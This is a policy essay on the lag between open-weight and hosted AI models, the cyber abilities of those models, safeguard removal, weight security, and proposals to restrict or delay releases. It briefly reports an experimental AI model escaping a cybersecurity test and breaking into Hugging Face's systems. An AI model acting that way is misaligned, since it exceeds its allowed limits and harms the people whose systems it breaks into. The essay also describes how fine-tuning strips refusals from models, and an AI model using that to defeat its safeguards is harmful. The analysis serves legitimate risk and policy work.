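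Hosts have some advantage against distillation, because distilling a large model takes a great many requests, which are easier to notice than one hacker's conversation. But a distiller can look like an ordinary heavy user, and a host that blocks too readily will lose customers who pay well. Hosts' efforts will most likely force Chinese laboratories to spend more time and money collecting the answers, which will delay everyone who downloads those laboratories' models.

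### Theft of the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five levels of security against theft, each defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
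| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Level 3 matters most for keeping weights from small actors, since few criminal or militant groups could mount an attack too large for it to stop. The higher levels matter indirectly, because a state that stole a model might leak it or give it to a group it sponsors, as Iran did with drones. The RAND team thought in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work and help from governments.

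Developers rarely say which of RAND's security levels they meet. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommends level 2 for models that pass its first thresholds for biological and cyber misuse, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations don't establish what security the company has achieved. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 measures meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target it specifically. That is roughly RAND's level 3 without the protection against sophisticated insiders.

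Anthropic's security work still seems unfinished. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also offers Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so protecting the model depends on their security too.

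### A control in the hands of a few companies

Hosting is the control in this history most likely to have kept small actors from something they could otherwise have used at once. A gang needs no factory, supplier or training to use Mythos 5, only an account, and Anthropic decides who gets one.

Restricting access also causes fairly little disruption when a host targets particular uses. At launch, Fable 5 passed fewer than one session in twenty to the older model. The June order stopped every session for almost three weeks because it restricted access by nationality, which the company couldn't determine. A government that wants to restrict access again would do better to ask for blocks on specific tasks, which the host can apply. It will still need some way to check the host's work, because a company that is losing sales to its own safeguards has a reason to relax them.

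The delay lasts only while every developer with a comparable model holds it back. In spring 2026 very few companies had such a model, and a letter or a request from the US government could get Anthropic and OpenAI to hold theirs back. The government had no such power over Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

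## How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

A host's restrictions delay small actors only until they can download a model that does the same things. The open-weight lag is the time between a hosted model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers tested and the date they measured from.

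### Counting the days

Researchers measure the lag by giving both kinds of model the same test, finding the earliest hosted model that scored at least as high as the open-weight one, and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available hosted model to reach that score.

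By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368 by then. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Someone willing to use a Chinese open-weight model was therefore about three months closer to the frontier than someone who would use only American ones.

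Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend in the lag. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

All these figures measure past lags, meaning how old a hosted model was when an open-weight model matched it. A hospital's security team would rather know when an open-weight model will match today's best hosted one, but nobody can measure that until it happens. Past lags are the best available guide, though they could mislead if hosted models have just made an unusually large jump.

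### General ability

Epoch AI has made two estimates of the lag with its own general index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In October 2025, it put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not lower by a statistically significant margin. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so Epoch AI treated it as having caught up after about 14 months. Llama 3.1, by contrast, was level with the best hosted model for a while in 2024.

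In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, it estimated how far back one had to go to find a hosted model that the day's best open-weight model could plausibly match. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher. Changing that rule alters the result by more than the two years' estimates differ, and four months lies well inside the earlier estimate's interval. The two figures are therefore weak evidence that the gap has grown.

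Epoch AI warns that its method probably understates the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are kept private. When questions are public, they can leak into a model's training data, or a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. An independent analysis in 2026 compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. It divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first hosted model passing a step and the first open-weight model doing so. Across roughly 110 such measurements, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had widened since.

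The figure from private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server lowers the score. Some of these benchmarks were also not fully private, and developers of hosted models may have had more access to them. But the figure from public benchmarks would be right only if leakage were a very minor problem.

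The gap also depends on the task. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that a single number can't show which tasks open-weight models have caught up on. Leading American laboratories pay heavily for new training data and practice environments, and the laboratories trailing them, many of them Chinese, buy the same things later at a steep discount. That works well for coding, which everyone has been training on for years. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle more in specialised fields such as law and accounting, where the data are more private. He suspects that Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but still considers their models strong. In one less familiar test, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

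People also disagree about when the lag begins. Raschka counts from the day the public could use a hosted model, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's selected partners, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview in April, two months before the public could use a model of that class. Counting from the public release therefore makes the lag two months shorter for anything Mythos Preview could already do. Defenders with early access should count from April, when they could start work.

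### Hacking ability

The lag in hacking ability matters more for misuse than the lag on a general index, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured it most thoroughly. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

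AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a hosted model five months older.

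The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, starting from inside the network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a hosted model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even then. AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

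The open-weight models were cheaper to use. A full run on the network took up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At the developers' advertised prices, that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so it may have paid different amounts.

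Low prices partly make up for low reliability. If a model succeeds in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success and twenty give 88%. A real victim might notice the failures, but AISI's network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Other tests produce different results for almost the same models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's combined hacking index. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark about finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests the closely related skill of turning a vulnerability into a working attack.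 A company advertising the model would naturally choose the CyberGym result.

ExploitBench also showed a weakness in Kimi K3, which AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested in July. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code, on any of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The strongest hosted models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly here despite good general scores, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests and so people collecting training data can't get the answers. This is plausible but hard to check from outside Moonshot.

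| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023–2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, models from January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
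| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model | 2 months at release, 3 months on 3 December |

The trends also differ. The lag AISI measured in hacking shrank between 2025 and 2026, while the 17-benchmark analysis found that the general gap was widening. Both could be right, since Chinese laboratories have been training their models specifically for security work. About half a year is a fair central figure for planning against hackers, and relying on the full ten months would be a considerable risk.

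### From April to November 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months, an equivalent model should have become available for anyone to download between 7 August and 7 November.

Kimi K3 arrived slightly before that window, and Moonshot promised to release its weights by 27 July. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the network in six of ten attempts by May. An open-weight model could therefore occasionally do what the hosted one did more often than not. Whether that counts as catching up depends on how reliably an attacker needs to succeed.

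Kimi K3.1 Pro came much closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, calls it the first open-weight model to reach the level of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 211 days after the Mythos Preview announcement and three days before the window ended.

AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security than "The Last Ones". Faisal (2026) gives the detailed results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. On a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network with no passwords, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never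 quite finished. Each successful run cost about $42. Neither model got through the hardest network, which has no deliberate way in.

With so few attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro could be somewhat better or worse than Mythos 5. AISI also compared it with Mythos 5 instead of Mythos Preview, and did not test how well it writes exploits, which was Kimi K3's weak point. Still, by November anyone could probably download a model about as good as Mythos Preview at attacking small networks. It is not yet known whether that model is also as good at finding and exploiting new flaws in widely used software, the ability that made Anthropic hold Mythos Preview back.

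AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October, about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and published the weights in November, nearly five months after Mythos 5. But hosted models improved so much in the spring that open-weight models with the same lag are now far more capable of carrying out attacks.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. By 23 October, it was also sharing first place on Epoch AI's general index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A lag of four to seven months from that date would have open-weight models matching Astra between late February and late May 2027. AISI says more cautiously that open-weight models will probably reach today's hosted frontier during 2027.

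### Models that run on a home computer

Many small actors can afford to rent the processors for a large open-weight model, but renting requires a payment and leaves a record with the supplier. Running a model on a home computer leaves no such record, so the lag between the best hosted models and those that fit on a consumer graphics card also matters.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that this lag was a year or less. Its list of work on open-weight models, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer estimate. The data behind its May 2026 index allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored about 145 in February 2026. Stored at 4 bits each, that many parameters take up

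35 billion × 0.5 bytes = 17.5 gigabytes,

which fits on a high-end gaming card. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142 a year earlier and OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 ten months earlier. A lag of ten months to a year therefore still looks about right. The margin of error on the Qwen score is wide, however, and squeezing a model down to 4 bits usually costs it some ability.

By this estimate, a gaming computer should be able to run a model with the general ability of April 2026's best hosted models by about April 2027. Hacking ability may take longer, because hacking often requires a model to follow a plan for many hours, and home computers also run long tasks more slowly than data centres do. The extra delay mainly hinders people who can't rent hardware without attracting attention.

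### Why a release is permanent

A host that discovers a problem can withdraw its model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it could not withdraw the copies people already had.

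AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) notes that stopping downloads of a harmful model can still slow its spread, and that a developer can make the model obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement. Both measures work best on people who want a good model for ordinary purposes. Someone who wants the harmful ability has good reason to keep the old file and share it.

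Safeguards don't survive release much better. Users can simply leave out the filters and monitoring. Training to refuse dangerous requests is built into the weights, so it is released with the model, but users can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, and this can remove the refusals. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens them. Most small actors wouldn't have to do this themselves because, as Casper and colleagues point out, thousands of altered text models with weakened safeguards are already in circulation.

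Some developers release models with few safeguards to remove. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks when tested as Moonshot supplied it. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks in July, but too inconsistently to affect the results.

The same freedom makes open-weight models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and nobody can withdraw it overnight, the way Fable 5 was withdrawn from its customers in June. Safety researchers, including AISI's, also need the weights for some of their work.

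### Filtering the training data

If users can remove any safeguard added at the end of training, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The developer can remove documents about, say, how to make viruses more harmful from the pretraining text. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, whereas a model trained on filtered text learns much less of it.

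In the most encouraging result, from 2025, researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI removed material related to biological weapons from a model's training data, then tried to train the knowledge back in. According to AISI, filtering resisted this more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance elsewhere. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Anthropic reported similar success in reducing harmful abilities while keeping useful ones.

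But Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss. The reason is hard to establish because developers seldom publish how much they filtered or how. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field, and does little against narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. A larger model may also be able to infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless documents, and a developer might discover this only at the end of a long and expensive training run.

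Hacking material is particularly hard to filter out of training data. A programmer who wants to fix a vulnerability needs to understand how someone could exploit it, so the same documents teach attack and defence. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A developer that removed everything useful to hackers would probably have a much worse coding model, and coding is one of the main things customers want. Filtering is therefore most promising for biology, where relatively few users need the deleted material, and least promising for hacking, the ability that open-weight models have most clearly been acquiring in 2026.

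### Tamper-resistant training

Developers have also tried to train models so that later fine-tuning doesn't restore harmful abilities. In 2025 AISI reported that people could undo the existing methods in minutes, with only dozens of training examples. Casper and colleagues still treated such tamper resistance as an open problem in March 2026. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that fine-tuning burdensome.

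Such a burden could be useful. To restore knowledge that a developer has filtered out, someone has to find good material on the subject, prepare it and retrain the model competently. Small actors often lack the know-how to do this, whereas anyone can use a model that already has the knowledge. A criminal gang might give up, though a state laboratory could manage it easily.

If one skilled person succeeds and publishes the altered weights, anyone can download them, including the people the protection was most likely to stop. The protection also depends on every leading open-weight developer using it. A small actor who finds that one model lacks knowledge of biology can try another, much as Soviet buyers turned to French machine tools when a Japanese firm refused them.

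## Proposals to restrict or delay open-weight releases

Users can strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, so the best time to control an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it. In the United States, developers have so far decided for themselves whether to publish.

### Published weights in American law

American export rules generally don't cover material that anyone can already obtain, such as a library book or a free download. Officials made an exception for encryption software in the 1990s, but the Biden administration chose not to make one for AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control category for the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the category excluded any model whose weights were public. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a company in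 Dubai, but would not have needed one to publish them online.

Exempting open-weight models made some sense, because a licensing officer can refuse a particular buyer but can't control who copies a public file. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since restricting them would have achieved little. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the notice that repealed the rule, confirms that officials never enforced it, so neither exemption mattered in the end.

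In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. According to Longterm Wiki's *NTIA report on open-weight AI models*, the agency wanted officials to collect data and weigh the risks against the benefits before deciding whether to act. This was sensible when open-weight models were bad at hacking. But the advice implied that officials should reconsider as the models improved, and AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro attacks networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5 is a good reason to do so.

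### Why a few developers set the date

A small actor can use whichever capable model comes out first, so the wait depends on the earliest publisher:

wait = the smallest value, across all developers, of (months to match the hosted model + months the weights are held back).

Suppose developers A, B and C would match a new hosted model after five, seven and eight months. The table shows what happens if some of them delay releasing their weights by six months.

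| Who holds back | A publishes | B publishes | C publishes | Small actor's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 5 | Month 7 | Month 8 | 5 months |
| B and C | Month 5 | Month 13 | Month 14 | 5 months |
| A | Month 11 | Month 7 | Month 8 | 7 months |
| A and B | Month 11 | Month 13 | Month 8 | 8 months |
| All three | Month 11 | Month 13 | Month 14 | 11 months |

If the publisher of the most capable open-weight model keeps releasing its models, restraint by the publishers behind it gains no delay. If only the leader holds back, the delay lasts only until the next-best publisher catches up. In late 2026, the leader was Moonshot, and the other leading Chinese publishers were Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. Amazon had the best American open-weight model, and OpenAI and Reflection had published others. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* calls the French company Mistral the closest thing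 to a frontier-class open-weight laboratory outside the United States and China.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that DeepSeek's success showed start-ups how much attention an open release can attract from investors and talented staff. Chinese companies are also short of chips, and publishing the weights lets other companies serve the customers. People who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may also go on to buy its cloud services. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, over the previous year.

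These reasons for releasing open weights could weaken. A company with plenty of chips and loyal customers gains less from giving its best model away, and most American developers already keep theirs closed. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* recounts that Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, judged that one of its newer models "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Meta had rated the model high-risk before adding safeguards. If Chinese laboratories come to earn most of their money from hosted services, they may also decide to withhold their weights, for commercial reasons.

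### Licences for publication

The most direct change to American law would be to require developers to get a licence before publishing the weights of models above some level of ability. An essay in Just Security objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access, and that export controls do little about misuse at home. It argues for decisions on individual models instead of a general rule.

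Small actors would lose very little for now if the US restricted open-weight releases. If the government had blocked every American release in 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been the best open-weight model at the start of December. The restrictions would hurt American developers, and customers such as defence contractors who can't easily use Chinese software. Another Just Security essay predicts that shutting down American open-weight work would lead universities, start-ups and foreign governments to use Chinese models.

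That objection depends on who is ahead. If an American company were about to publish a model six months ahead of anything from China, a licensing requirement could delay small actors by up to six months. A licensing law that applied only to releases well beyond the best available model would harm American developers much less than one with a fixed threshold. It would also rarely apply, at least while Chinese laboratories lead.

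Developers would probably challenge any such law under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into a licensing system. The ruling in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case suggests limits on officials' discretion, firm deadlines and court review, all of which Congress could write into the law.

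### Restrictions on Chinese models

In July 2026 the argument turned to Chinese models. Some administration officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on these models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". It also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

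A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would bind American businesses and the cloud companies that serve them. Anyone else could still download the models from a foreign site, and people who already had a copy could keep using it. An extortion gang that already breaks computer-crime law is unlikely to obey the ban.

A ban on Chinese open-weight models could do Americans considerable harm. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. That summer, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the malicious code, because commercial American models had safeguards that made them refuse to examine some of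 it. Under a ban, it would have needed either special access from an American developer during the emergency or a weaker American open-weight model.

Sanctions might still delay small actors indirectly. If Moonshot lost customers, or had more trouble renting chips and collecting answers from American models, its next model might come out later, and everyone who downloads its models would wait longer. But this effect would take months and be hard to measure, while American users would lose their tools immediately.

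### Duties on download sites and cloud hosts

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The three obvious candidates are the sites that distribute the weights, the companies that run open-weight models for customers, and the companies that rent out only the chips.

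Download sites are the easiest to regulate, but regulating them would probably help the least. A government could order Hugging Face to remove a model, and casual users would stop finding it. But China has its own sharing sites, and people can pass files directly between their computers. A 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes in about 31 hours. Removal would therefore delay a determined person by a few days, most of which would go to finding a trustworthy copy. It would hurt academics and small firms more, because they rely on Hugging Face's documentation and on the variants other users have made.

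Regulating companies that run open-weight models for customers is more promising. Few people own enough hardware for a model the size of Kimi K3, so many pay a host to run it. The host could filter requests and ban customers, as Anthropic does. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*, which opposes export controls on open models, accepts that firms providing access are often best placed to act. A legal duty to do so would mainly affect users who want convenience, including careless criminals. Hosts would pay for the filters, and their customers would face mistaken refusals and lose some privacy.

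If these hosts became strict, a criminal could rent bare chips for about $64 an hour and run the model without any filters. The criminal would need someone who can set up a large model across two servers, which takes a real but fairly common skill. To prevent this, governments would have to make companies that rent out chips check what their customers run, which would create privacy problems.

### Testing before release

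Several writers want to let open-weight releases continue but make developers reduce the risks first. The Tech Policy Press essay calls a ban a "terrible idea" but argues that companies should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose combining technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society.

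Open-weight models need different tests from hosted models because users can alter the weights. Testers need to try the model both as supplied and after fine-tuning it to remove the refusals, which some users will do within days. For biology, they should also check whether somebody can restore knowledge that the developer filtered out, and how much skill and money that takes. Small developers would find these tests the hardest to afford unless a public body such as CAISI ran them.

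The choice of pass mark matters more than the choice of tests. One option is to measure how much a model adds to what people can already download, as Reflection did when it compared Beam with Kimi K3. This avoids penalizing a developer for a capability that is already widely available. But if every release may be slightly more capable than the last, a year of releases can produce a very dangerous model without any of them failing. The other option is an absolute limit on, say, how much a model helps a novice make a virus. A small actor could then obtain only models below the limit, if every leading developer observed it. If only American developers did, they would lose sales and the small actor would use a Chinese model.

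An absolute limit on hacking ability now looks too late unless officials set it above the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A limit on biological ability could still achieve a lot, because the laboratory evidence leaves more doubt about how much current models help, and filtering affects ordinary users less.

### A fixed delay

A milder proposal would let developers sell access to a model immediately but make them wait before publishing its weights. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro shortly before publishing its weights. During the wait, outsiders can test the model and the developer can still fix or withdraw it.

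If every leading developer had to wait three months before releasing a model's weights, a lag of about six months in hacking ability would grow to about nine. During the wait, a small actor could use the hosted version, with any safeguards the host had applied, or an older set of weights. Software companies could plan around the added delay because it would be predictable, unlike the delay from chip controls or sanctions.

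A three-month delay on open releases would leave hospitals and others who need to run models privately with slightly older ones. It would do more harm to Chinese start-ups with few chips, because they rely on others to serve their models and an open release attracts less attention when the model is no longer new. These start-ups would have a strong incentive to claim that a new model was only a minor update to one that had already completed the three-month wait. A uniform delay would also hold back harmless models unnecessarily, so it would be better to make the wait depend on test results.

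### China's position

China's government could delay small actors more than any American rule could, because it has power over the developers that publish first. Webster writes that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with some observers who took this as a promise to keep releasing weights whatever the risk. A 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, had already used the phrase "open source and openness". The second of the speech's four main points was about security and control, and Xi ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster thinks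 the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

Analysts differ on what might tip that balance. Some expect Beijing to fear that dissidents will use open models. Webster thinks this unlikely, because officials already watch Chinese online platforms closely and the models have some built-in political censorship. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more plausible trigger. *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy, as saying that China "may make the same calculation as the US" as its models approach Mythos. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks Beijing may be divided between confidence in the country's open-source laboratories and worry about what their models can do.

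The commerce ministry had by then been discussing restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. One idea, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, was to limit foreigners' downloads of weights while letting them use hosted services. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators against tighter controls.

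The draft that appeared on 16 October was closer to the lighter end of that range. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), most AI would remain freely exportable, open-source releases would get simplified licences, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Hosted access from abroad would also be exempt. This is nearly the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which restricted access to hosted models and did not apply to published weights.

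Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, relays details of China's draft export controls from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data". It also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ability in the world's top ten. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to release models openly.

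These thresholds are better suited to protecting a government's most valuable technology than to preventing misuse by small actors. A model in the top ten this year will drop out as better ones appear, but it will still be as good at hacking as before. And a model with 35 billion parameters, small enough for a gaming computer, might match the best hosted models of April 2026 without reaching any of the three thresholds. Other parts of the draft are more relevant. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. A good general coding model can do some of both, so the effect of these entries will depend largely on whether officials apply them to general models or only to specialised tools.

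The first evidence suggests that regulation will be light. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 19 days after the draft, even though People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world, which puts it well above 2 trillion parameters. The Communist Party-owned newspaper was celebrating the release in late November. But CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* sees a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, offers what is probably the better reading, that Beijing isn't stopping the releases but has made clear that it can. A registration system hardly restricts releases while officials approve everything, but they could start refusing without a new law.

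### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China could cover almost every developer that might plausibly publish first. AsiaOne reports that the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet that month, and Hall expected them to discuss AI safety. Neither report mentions a limit on open weights, which would go much further than an incident channel.

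An agreement to hold back models above a certain level of hacking or biological ability would leave small actors with the older weights already available, stolen copies, and whatever developers in countries outside the agreement published. Mistral and a few other developers would need to join before their models reached that level. Public releases would be easy to monitor, since a company can't publish weights in secret, but a release that broke the agreement couldn't be undone. Inspectors would have more trouble noticing if a government secretly gave a model to a group it sponsored.

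Washington would give up little in such a deal, because leading American companies already keep their best models closed. Beijing would give up much of what makes Chinese models popular abroad, and would presumably want something in return, such as more chips. But Chinese hospitals and power companies are also exposed to attacks by anyone who downloads Kimi, so Beijing has its own reason to agree. CoCom lasted 45 years without a treaty, although its members were allies.

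### The case for openness

The industry letter reproduced in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights lower prices through competition and let customers keep control of their data. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks" because developers can't control them after release. Nvidia sells chips to anyone running a model, so it gains from openness whether or not the argument is right. The argument is still good. According to Xinhua, Kimi K3 costs a third as much as Claude Fable 5 through Moonshot's own service, and rival hosts can offer the same weights for less.

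Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* responds that this view rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. OpenAI has a clear interest in the question. Investment in frontier models is still very large, which suggests that the effect has been small so far.

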